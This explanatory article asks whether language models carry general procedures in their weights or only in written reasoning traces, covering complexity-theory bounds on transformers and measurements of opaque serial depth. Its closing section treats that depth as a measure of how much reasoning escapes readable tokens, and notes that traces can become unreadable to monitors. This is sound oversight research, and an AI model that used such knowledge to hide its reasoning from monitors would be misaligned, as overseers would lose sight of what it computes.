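# Chain of thought as an external general algorithm: whether language models keep general procedures in their reasoning traces or in their weights

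## The question and the terms it needs

Chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. For a mathematics problem, it looks much like a student's written working. Models that write such text solve many problems that they get wrong when they must answer immediately, and researchers disagree about why. Perhaps the model itself holds only a large collection of rough rules, and general methods such as long addition or systematic search exist only in the text. Or perhaps training builds general methods into the model, which could then use them whether or not it writes anything down. The answer also matters to a dispute about whether AI systems will come to act as agents.

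### Layers, passes and tokens

A language model takes all the tokens so far and produces the next one. Tokens are short pieces of text, such as a word, part of a word or a number. Almost every leading model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that sends the text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, mixes in information from the other tokens, transforms the result and passes it to the next layer. What a layer does depends on its weights, which are numbers that are set in training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token.

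Developers choose the number of layers before training, and a standard transformer can't add more for a harder question, so "2 + 2" and a ten-digit multiplication go through the same layers. A longer question takes more total computation because every layer processes every token, but each layer processes the tokens in parallel. The amount of serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the previous one, doesn't grow. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gave this as part of the reason why language models of the time could write fluent prose and simple programs but failed to add long numbers.

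Writing loosens the limit because, after each pass, the software appends the new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This makes a result from the top layer available to the bottom layer. A model that writes a hundred tokens before its answer has gone through its layers a hundred times in sequence. However much a pass computes, it can send only one token back to the bottom layer. Later passes can also look up numbers that the layers computed for earlier tokens, but each layer can read only those from lower in the stack, and the network could recompute all of them from the text. Proofs of how much power this loop adds in principle come next.

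### From scratch paper to long traces

Chain-of-thought prompting seems to have started with hobbyists. According to the essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, anonymous posters on the forum 4chan noticed in late 2020 that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, could solve mathematics problems it had just failed if they asked it to show its work. The essay compares this to scratch paper, which lets someone multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 write down the partial products they would soon lose track of in their head.

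Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation in a "scratchpad" before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) then got a similar effect without training in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples before the question, which more than doubled the scores of the largest models in the GPT family and Google's PaLM family on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The gain was tiny or negative on problems that need only one step. Wei and colleagues' name for the written steps, "chain of thought", is still used, and "trace" is a shorter alternative.

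In 2022, reasoning traces ran to a few sentences. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, made them far longer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model trained this way to use its chain of thought, whose accuracy rose steadily with the time it spent on a problem. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed the process in much more detail. Its first model, R1-Zero, earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Although nothing rewarded length, its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, while its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the developers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 late in training, length and accuracy both jumped. In two later projects surveyed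 in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), responses settled at about 5,000 and 9,000 tokens.

So training that rewarded only correct answers led the models to write more. This suggests that writing more was the easiest way to get correct answers, at least from where these models started. It doesn't show what happened inside the weights during training.

### One sum, done two ways

A heuristic is a rule that gives the right output on some range of inputs but isn't guaranteed to outside it. A general algorithm is a procedure that solves every instance of a problem, whatever its size, given enough steps. *Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025), which calls for more research on which algorithms language models use, defines an algorithm in the usual way, as a finite set of rules or operations for turning inputs into outputs. A large enough set of heuristics also meets that definition, so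 the word "general" is needed to tell the two apart.

A model can answer 478 + 356 at once. In Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's openly available models, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the model produces the answer, 834, in exactly one forward pass. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the insides of four such models as they did arithmetic of this kind. For 226 − 68 they found, among others, a neuron (a small unit inside a layer) that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many such neurons, each with its own pattern, together raise the score of 158 above that of every other candidate.

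An invented version for 478 + 356 might have one rule that favours results from 825 to 840 when the two numbers are about this large, and another that favours results ending in 4 when the last digits are 8 and 6. Only 834 satisfies both rules, and finding it involves no carrying. The method is quick and correct here, but it does not provide a way to add two twenty-digit numbers.

The same sum in writing, roughly in the format that Nye and colleagues used for training, goes like this:

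| Line | Digits still to add | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 478 + 356 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 47 + 35 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 + 3 | 34 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 834 | 0 |

Each line follows from the one above it. Eight plus six is 14, so we write 4 in the answer and carry 1. Seven plus five plus the carried 1 is 13, so we write 3 and carry 1 again. Four plus three plus 1 is 8, which completes the sum because no digits remain. Adding twenty-digit numbers would use the same procedure and take twenty-one lines, counting line 0.

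### Step rule, state and control

The written sum needs three things. The step rule turns one line into the next. The state is the information that must be kept between steps, which here is the remaining digits, the answer so far and the carry. The control determines which step comes next and when to stop.

The step rule takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, few enough for a model to memorise. A general algorithm can therefore run on a memorised step rule. But the model must also find the right digits in the text and copy the rest without error, which gets harder as the numbers get longer. If copying fails at sixty digits, the model's use of the method is not general, even though the written method is.

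Most obviously, writing supplies state, a stored record of intermediate results. Nye and colleagues point out that a model with a scratchpad doesn't have to keep every intermediate result in its activations, the temporary numbers inside the network. They also argue that writing a result down as a definite token should stop small errors from building up. For example, the network could represent a carry internally as something like 0.8, but it has to write either 0 or 1.

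Control is harder to place. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936), written when "computer" still meant a person who calculates, imagines a worker who does one step per sitting, then leaves and forgets everything. Before leaving, the worker writes a note explaining how to carry out one more step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape together completely determine the state of progress. A forward pass is a lot like one of these sittings. However, the worker still has to understand the note, and the paper doesn't contain that ability.

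Traces differ in how much of the note they contain. In the addition table, the shrinking list of digits serves as the note, since an empty list means stop. When Nye and colleagues trained a model to predict the output of Python programs, the trace showed each line of code as it ran, followed by the values of all the variables, so it recorded both control and state. On small synthetic programs, the fine-tuned model got 41.5% right with these traces and 20% without them.

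The traces of R1-Zero look messier. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, partway through training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when it reconsidered what it had written. A written "wait" steers what follows, so it is part of the control. But a forward pass produced it at that moment without any instruction in the text to do so. A trace also does not enforce good control. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that scratchpads make state persist but neither constrain nor check the move from one state to the next.

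Everyone can agree that the step rule, which turns the text so far into the next step, is in the weights, because a forward pass produces every token. People can still disagree about where the state and the control are located, and whether the generality of the result comes from the weights or from the written trace.

### Three positions

On the consolidation view, training gradually replaces many heuristics in the weights with one general algorithm, also in the weights. The argument is that heuristics require a new rule for each new region of cases, whereas a general algorithm has to be learned only once, so training on a huge variety of text should favour the algorithm. A sensible version of this view holds that the network keeps state and control internally as far as its layers allow, and that a trace extends a method the model already has to problems too large for one pass.

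The external-procedure view holds that the weights stay largely heuristic and that the general algorithm exists only when the model writes it out. Training text is full of worked solutions to imitate, and once a model can write out a method, training puts less pressure on the weights to implement it. Nikankin and colleagues found direct support for this view inside trained models, although only for short sums. The view also fits the growth of traces under reinforcement learning. It has more trouble explaining how a model keeps a proof or a search on course for thousands of tokens, because that takes a long run of good choices about what to do next, and a bag of heuristics may not be able to make them. If the weights turned out to contain a general skill at choosing steps, much of the consolidation view would hold after all, because the step rule would itself be general.

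The mixed view is that the answer varies by task. Eberle and colleagues mention one mechanism that would produce this variation, amortized inference, in which a model compresses the routines it uses often into a direct mapping from question to answer. The model would then solve common and shallow problems from its weights, and rare or long ones in its reasoning trace. This view is probably the easiest to believe, but it fits any result unless its proponents specify in advance which tasks fall on which side. The obvious candidates for a dividing line are how many serial steps a task needs and how often it came up in training.

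The positions come apart when someone interferes with the trace:

| View | Steps removed | Steps altered | Steps lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Accuracy holds for problems that fit in one pass | The answer mostly stays right | Little gain, except on problems too big for one pass |
| External procedures | Accuracy drops to what the heuristics cover | The answer follows the altered step | Larger problems become solvable if the extra tokens carry real steps |
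| Mixture | Accuracy holds on short or familiar tasks only | The answer follows the change on long, unfamiliar tasks | Gains on long, unfamiliar tasks only |

Removing the reasoning steps can mean deleting them, replacing them with filler, or moving them after the answer. Wei and colleagues replaced the steps with a row of dots, as many as the characters in the equation needed to solve the problem, and the models did about as well as with no steps at all. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. For those models, extra forward passes were not enough, and the content of the steps mattered. A drop in accuracy without the steps is still weaker evidence against consolidation than it seems, because the problem may have needed more sequential computation than one pass allows, or the model may have had little practice at answering without steps.

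Altering the trace gives sharper predictions. Suppose an experimenter changes the carry in line 1 of the sum from 1 to 0. A model that relies on the written steps will now reach 824, while a model that has already done the sum internally will still output 834. A model following a written procedure could also reach 834 if the procedure includes a check that catches the error, so 834 is evidence of consolidation only if the trace contains no correction.

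The question about longer reasoning traces is what the extra tokens contain. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding a small image-and-text model for longer responses made them much longer but barely changed accuracy. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) compared several ways of encouraging length, and all of them hurt performance except one that rewarded reasoning actions instead of length. These results are consistent with both views, since padding stores no useful state for a model that relies on its trace, and a model with the method already in its weights wouldn't need it.

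A better test makes the problem itself longer. Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. The models failed completely without a scratchpad, but when they used one, their performance improved with model size. This favours the external-procedure view, though the largest model had only a billion weights and the test sums were at most two digits longer than the longest training sums.

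## What theory proves about fixed-depth transformers with intermediate tokens

Experiments can test sums only up to some length, but theorists can cover every length by studying a transformer's expressivity, which is what it could compute with the best possible weights. This leaves open whether training would find those weights. Theorists mostly study fixed-depth transformers, whose number of layers stays the same as the input grows. Without intermediate tokens, such a transformer can solve only a rather small class of problems at every length, but with enough of them it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Part of this gap depends on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

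### Circuits and classes

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its one input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures serial computation. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, argue that circuits are a better standard for assessing transformers than the older ranking of languages by grammar, because a transformer is also a fixed stack of parallel stages.

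A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs can be any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity classes group problems by how fast the circuits must grow with n, or how fast an ordinary program's time and memory must grow. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Logarithmic growth is far slower. Each time n doubles, log n goes up by one, so it is about 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million.

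| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Telling whether a string has an odd number of 1s |
| NC1 | Circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows like log n | Combining n rearrangements of five objects |
| L | Programs whose working memory grows like log n | Following arrows from point to point, with one arrow out of each |
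| P | Programs whose running time grows polynomially | Working out the output of a given circuit |

The circuits in the first three rows must also have polynomial size. Computer scientists have proved that each class contains all the classes above it in the table, provided a simple program can produce the circuit for any input length. They have also proved that TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, because AC0 circuits can't tell an odd count from an even one. They have only conjectured that the other classes in the table differ. Nobody has shown that NC1, or even P, contains a problem outside TC0. Almost everyone expects that both do, since if P were equal to TC0, every efficient program could be rewritten to run in a fixed number of parallel stages.

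### What one pass can compute

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a single pass of a log-precision transformer stays within TC0. "Log-precision" means that the numbers inside the network have on the order of log n bits, just enough to point to any position in an input of length n. Roughly, the proof works because each layer computes sums, products and weighted averages, and majority gates can do this for such short numbers in a fixed number of levels. A fixed stack of layers therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the transformer's high parallelism, which also made it practical to train at huge scale. They expect any equally parallel architecture to have similar limits.

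A pass can do even less with fewer bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer stays within AC0 if its numbers keep the same number of bits however long the input is. Such a transformer can't count once the input is long enough. Their example is Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose 16-bit format has no number between 256 and 258. A running count in that format would get stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back down.

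Li and colleagues also proved the TC0 bound for log-precision transformers with rounding after every addition, as happens on real hardware, whereas earlier proofs rounded only at the end. Their proof covers fixed-point numbers, but they left open whether the bound holds for the floating-point numbers that real models use.

These classes are small, but they include some general algorithms that look serial on paper, such as column addition. In the written sum of 478 and 356, each column needs the carry from the column to its right. But a carry enters a column exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9. A circuit can check this for all columns at the same time, with an AND over the columns in between and an OR over the places where the carry could start, so its depth is the same for twenty digits as for three. Multiplication and division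 of long numbers need majority gates, but they are also in TC0.

### How power grows with the length of the trace

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer gains from writing, depending on how fast the trace grows with the input. If a transformer may write t tokens before it answers, they showed that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n).

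CoT(t) is the set of problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens. TIME(t) is the set a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and SPACE(t + log n) is the set it can solve with about t + log n cells of memory. The transformer can solve every problem in TIME(t), and every problem it can solve is in SPACE(t + log n).

With a logarithmic trace, about twenty tokens for an input of a million tokens, the transformer stays within L, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem where so few steps would help. Under their own precision assumptions, Li and colleagues tightened this to the bounds that hold with no trace. They argue that a trace of log n tokens can take only polynomially many forms, so a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. This method fails for longer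 traces because they have too many possible forms.

With a linear trace, whose length is a fixed multiple of the input length, a transformer can recognise every regular language. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once from left to right. With a polynomial trace, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. With about n² steps, for example, a transformer could run a depth-first search to check whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for polynomially many passes is probably impractical. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that allowing even slightly more steps strictly increases what transformers can compute.

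The proof that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens is constructive, so it shows one way the work could be divided between text and weights. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head at one place on the tape, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. In the construction, each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction the head moved in one step. No token holds the whole tape, so the network has to work out which symbol is under the head. An attention layer averages all the moves so far, which gives the head's position divided by the number of tokens. Normalisation removes the divisor, and another attention layer then finds the last time the machine wrote at that position. A feed-forward layer looks up the next step in the table.

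The weights contain that table and a general method for finding things in the text, and everything that changes during the run is in the trace. The machine can be a universal one, which takes a program as part of its input. One fixed set of weights could then run any program in the prompt, given enough tokens.

The proof assumes an idealised transformer. Its numbers have logarithmic precision, its attention averages equally over only the best-matching positions, each position attends only to strictly earlier ones, and its normalisation is slightly more flexible than standard. The upper limits on what t tokens can do hold with or without these architectural changes.

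### One gate per token

Li and colleagues studied Boolean circuits instead of the Turing machines that Merrill and Sabharwal had used. They proved that a transformer with constant precision and a fixed number of layers can compute anything a circuit of size T can by writing T intermediate steps. Each token records the value of one gate.

A circuit with two inputs and two gates shows the method. The inputs are bits 1 and 2, gate 3 computes NOT bit 1, and gate 4 computes bit 2 AND gate 3. Position encodings are vectors that normally indicate where a token stands in the text. Here, the encoding at each position also gives the type of the next gate and the indices of its inputs. If the input is 0 1, attention fetches bit 1, the feed-forward layer flips it, and the model writes 1 as the value of gate 3. On the next pass, attention fetches bit 2 and the token just written. Both are 1, so the model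 writes 1, which is the output of the circuit.

The same method works for a circuit of any depth, because each value the model writes goes back into the first layer at the next step. Li and colleagues say this explains why a row of dots, which carries no intermediate results, did not help the models Wei and colleagues tested.

A real step could do much more than compute one gate. Li and colleagues show that, with log precision and a network width that can grow polynomially with the input length, the pass that produces each token can simulate a whole TC0 circuit. A trace of T tokens can then simulate T + 1 such circuits in sequence. How much of a problem a model needs to write down therefore depends on how much it can compute in each pass.

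The gate-per-token theorem is limited because the wiring is part of the model, so a longer input needs a different circuit and different position encodings. This gives a family of programs, one for each input length, rather than one procedure that works at every length. The class it covers, polynomial-size circuits, even includes some problems that no computer program can solve, because there need not be any way to find the right circuit for each length. The theorem is good evidence for the value of serial steps, but the Turing machine construction is a better model of a general algorithm.

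### Rearranging five objects

The clearest example of a problem that seems to need written steps is tracking the order of five objects as someone rearranges them. The task is to give the order after n instructions, for any n. Suppose the objects start as ABCDE, and the instructions are to swap the first two, move the last to the front, and reverse the order. The order becomes BACDE, then EBACD, then DCABE.

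Five objects have only 120 arrangements, and there are 120 possible instructions for rearranging them. A model that writes down the arrangement after each instruction therefore needs a lookup table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, which it could memorise. With this table, the model can handle a list of instructions of any length, as long as it finds the right instruction each time.

The obvious approach in one pass is to combine neighbouring instructions. The first and second together amount to a single rearrangement, as do the third and fourth. The network can combine all these pairs in parallel, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 instructions takes ten rounds and a list of 2,048 takes eleven. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few. If the number of layers can grow like log n, where n is the length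 of the list, one pass is enough for this problem and for every other regular language. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves a version of this with softmax attention and rounded numbers.

Some versions of the problem can be solved with a fixed number of layers. If every instruction only rotates the row by some number of places, the order of the instructions doesn't matter, and a single pass can add up the rotations and take the remainder after dividing by five. With four objects or fewer, any mix of rearrangements breaks down into a fixed number of counting problems of this kind, but this no longer holds with five.

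David Barrington's 1986 theorem gives a stronger reason for doubt. It shows that a very simple circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of rearrangements of five objects. If a log-precision transformer could solve the five-object problem in one pass at every length, TC0 would therefore equal NC1, which almost nobody believes. The case against a one-pass solution depends entirely on the well-tested conjecture that the two classes differ.

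Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task, with fresh random examples at every step. Without a trace, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. With a trace of partial results, even models with few layers learned the task well. To check that the extra training targets weren't responsible, the researchers trained other models to predict the same partial results without reading them back, and these models did not solve the task. Shallow models could add numbers modulo 7, a counting problem, without a trace at moderate lengths. These results match the theory's predictions, but the researchers trained a separate model for each length, so the experiment doesn't show that any one model had learned a procedure for all lengths.

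### Closer to real transformers

Most proofs that transformers with a trace can simulate any Turing machine use hard attention, in which a position attends only to its best matches. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every earlier position some weight. In a long enough text, the many small weights on irrelevant positions can add up to more than the weight on the relevant one.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by simulating a different kind of computer, a counter machine. A counter machine has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero, and in principle it can compute anything a Turing machine can. Softmax attention is good at measuring how often a token has appeared, so the trace can store the counters' values. For arbitrary inputs, the construction also needs relative position encodings, which adjust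 attention according to the tokens' relative positions. Without them, the counting language behind the proof can't recognise even palindromes. The proof also scales attention scores up with the length of the text. The paper proves that a model trained on short inputs will work on longer ones, but only for an idealised learner that always picks a small, simple transformer that fits the shorter inputs.

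Brösamle and Eckstein instead use transformers whose depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest run they must handle. These transformers use softmax attention and rounded numbers. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, which cannot represent every integer above 256, would still be precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens. Earlier log-precision constructions can fail at short lengths even with 32-bit numbers.

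The theory also covers traces with summaries. The model ends each segment of reasoning with a summary, and the next segment starts from that summary alone. The text the model must keep in context then grows with the memory the problem needs, not with the number of steps. A search that takes a billion steps but stores only one position at a time would fit in a short context.

Brösamle and Eckstein compare what the main constructions need in order to simulate t steps of a Turing machine:

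| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Layers | Tokens in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard | Grow like log t | Fixed | About t |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | Fixed | About t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Grow like t | Fixed | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Grow like log log t | Grow like log t | About t |

Every construction in the table requires some resource to grow. Li and colleagues keep both precision and depth fixed, but their position encodings must contain the whole circuit. None of these constructions describes a single model of fixed size and precision that can simulate every machine for an unlimited number of steps, and no real model could do that either. The results agree that written steps allow serial computation with reasonable overhead, except in Jiang and colleagues' construction, where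 the overhead is enormous.

Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, show that other assumptions can yield a much weaker model. They study the original transformer design, in which one stack of layers processes the input and another produces the output, with fixed-precision numbers and no position encodings. If such a model writes forever, it ends up in a loop in which no token appears twice. Logical formulas that never refer back to their own output can describe everything it writes, so feeding its output back in adds no fundamental power. The model can check whether an input contains exactly five a's, but it can't always tell whether there are more a's than b's.

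Leading language models are built differently and do have information about position, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. It does show that a model gains computational power from having its tokens fed back only if it can locate earlier results in the text.

### A bound that needs no conjecture

The case for written steps at log precision has so far assumed that TC0 is smaller than NC1 or P. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit on one task without that assumption, for any fixed number of layers. An earlier paper, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), proved that a single layer can't reliably compose two functions once their domain is larger than the layer's parameters.

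Their task is a chain of lookups. The prompt contains L tables, a starting value and a query made up of a few more values. The starting value determines which entry to look up in table 1. That entry and part of the query determine which entry to look up in table 2, and so on up to table L. The tables are in reverse order, with table L at the beginning of the prompt and the starting value and query at the end. In the transformers behind today's language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. So the computation at table L's tokens can't depend on which entry will be needed, and the lookups have to be done one at a time at the end of the prompt.

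Chen and colleagues model a transformer as a conversation between players in a line, each of whom holds one piece of the prompt and forgets the questions later players have asked. Each layer is one round of the conversation. They prove that L rounds are not enough for L lookups when bandwidth is limited. A very small transformer can do the task with one more layer, and a single-layer transformer can do it if it writes down the L intermediate results. A trace therefore makes the task far easier, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

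The theorem applies when

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

H is the number of attention heads (parts of a layer that each fetch information separately), d is the size of what each head fetches, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the length of the prompt. The left side measures how much information a layer can bring to one position. The exponent on the right shrinks very quickly as layers are added.

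Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, applies the formula to Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. It has 28 layers and 28 heads of size 128, and it uses 16-bit numbers, so the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. To meet the condition, the prompt would need at least 57,344^(2^112) tokens, or about 10^(10^34.4), a number with more than 10^34 digits. For the 32-billion-weight version, which has 64 layers, the figure is about 10^(10^77.8).

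So the theorem guarantees failure only on prompts too long to exist. Qwen may still fail on much shorter prompts, since the formula gives only the length at which this particular proof starts to work. But the bound can't explain why a model gets a particular question wrong.

### From theorems to trained models

Limits proved for every setting of the weights also apply to trained models, but a proof that some setting solves a problem doesn't show that training will find that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point about their own constructions, and Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train on regular languages even though suitable weights exist. A proof that a transformer with a trace can run any algorithm therefore doesn't show that a trained language model's trace is an algorithm.

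These limits concern behaviour as n grows without bound, and they assume the model must answer every input correctly. A real model has a maximum input length and can be useful despite rare mistakes. Ten rounds of pairing are enough for a thousand rearrangements, and large models have dozens of layers, so the conjecture about TC0 doesn't stop such a model from holding a method that works for every list it will receive. Training may well favour written steps on inputs much shorter than those for which the theorems make them necessary.

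The theorems are compatible with much of the consolidation view. They give good reason to doubt that a fixed-depth network could hold a complete one-pass method for solving inherently serial problems of any size, but they don't rule out one-pass methods for shallow problems such as addition. Nikankin and colleagues found that models added with heuristics even though they could in principle have used the parallel carry rule, so the heuristics probably came from training rather than from a lack of expressive power.

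The constructions support the external-procedure view, but they also require a general algorithm in the weights. As with written addition, a memorised step rule is enough only if the model can also find the right items in the text. In the Turing machine construction, the model must find the last symbol written at a given tape position, however long ago that was. This search is itself a general algorithm, though a shallow one, and it has to be in the weights. A network with only heuristics that work at familiar distances would fail to find the right symbols as the trace grew.

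A small experiment by Brösamle and Eckstein suggests that this matters in practice. They trained small transformers to imitate depth-first search on Sudoku puzzles, a method that works on any puzzle if carried out correctly. Models that wrote ordinary traces failed once the text passed a certain length. Models of the same size that wrote summaries, and so never had to process a long text, reliably solved very hard puzzles. For the models with ordinary traces, switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but increasing the model size clearly helped. Both kinds of model were trained on the same search method, so the failures probably came from the work the weights had to do at each step.

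## How much serial computation real models can do between tokens

Judging what an actual model could compute in one forward pass requires a number for that model, because limits proved for ever-longer inputs don't settle the question. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. In an ordinary language model the readable steps are the tokens, so the measure covers a single pass.

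### Counting operations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure serial computation by circuit depth rather than by counting layers, because people use the word "layer" loosely. It isn't obvious whether a normalisation step is a layer of its own, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a plain one. They treat the network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. The depth of the network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of weights. Without the limit on size, a giant table of every possible input would make any network shallow. Opaque serial depth is the greatest such depth between one readable point and the readable points that feed into it.

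Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight, then applies a function that turns negative numbers into zero. That makes 2 operations in sequence.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, all at the same time (1), adds the results (2) and applies the same function (1), which makes 4. Adding four numbers takes two rounds because the additions can go in pairs.
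- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Wider layers would increase it only slightly, since adding even a thousand numbers takes only ten rounds of addition.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the depth of one circuit they know to be correct. This gives an upper bound. Their results for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, are as follows, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

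| Model | Layers | Formula | Upper bound at full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The serial depth of a transformer is O(L(log T + log D)), where L is the number of layers, T is the length of the text in tokens, D is how many numbers each layer holds for each token, and O means "up to a constant factor". Serial depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers and hardly at all with the length of the text or the width of the network. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the serial depth.

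### What thousands of operations amount to

The depth of 4,490 counts individual operations, and a single step of reasoning takes many of them. Most layers in Gemma 3 1B look back at only the last 512 tokens, and the longest path through one of these layers has 169 operations. Of these, 124 are rounds of adding up or searching long lists of numbers, and the other 45 are mostly single multiplications and rescalings. All 169 together do something like one round of fetching information from the text and one round of transforming it. The number of layers is probably a better guide to how many dependent steps a pass can perform, which would limit this model to about 26 fetches in a row.

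But 26 fetches in a row can replace far more than 26 lines of written working if the work can be divided, as it can when a network combines rearrangements in pairs. The limit matters most when each step needs the result of the previous one, as in the chained lookups that Chen and colleagues studied. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add the example of planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve this problem in general, so the researchers expect a shallow network to struggle to do much planning in one pass.

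We also can't tell from an upper bound how much of the available depth a model uses. Training can change how much it uses, for instance by teaching it to skip written steps, but can't add depth to a fixed stack of layers. The bound rules out any one-pass method that needs a deeper circuit, but applying it to a particular task requires a proof that the task needs more than 4,490 operations in sequence, and computer scientists can rarely prove such limits. The measure is more useful for comparing models than for predicting which questions a model will get wrong.

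### What counts as readable

The result depends on which points in the computation count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a point's content alone. They also suggest asking whether training shaped that content mainly to imitate human text or to look good to human readers.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into a rule that developers can apply before training. The work comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

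- The model learned to produce the output at that point by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Virtually every possible output got its meaning from that training, so nobody has added new symbols or free-form lists of numbers.
- Nobody has since changed the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

The rule also excludes training that sends error signals back through the tokens as if they were ordinary internal numbers. It allows normal reinforcement learning, even if the trace turns into gibberish, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the trace. This is a serious problem for monitoring a model, but it matters less for the question of where the model's procedures run, because a garbled trace still stores state outside the network and the model still has to read it back.

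Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. By packing two short numbers onto one wire, merging neighbouring operations and running others in parallel, they get a bound for Gemma 3 1B of

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

Here, 73 is the depth of each layer that attends to the previous 512 tokens, 79 is the depth of each layer that attends to the whole text, and 32 is the depth of the step that chooses the next token. The total is less than half the other figure for the same model, 4,490, so the absolute numbers mean little. The authors recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, counting both the same way.

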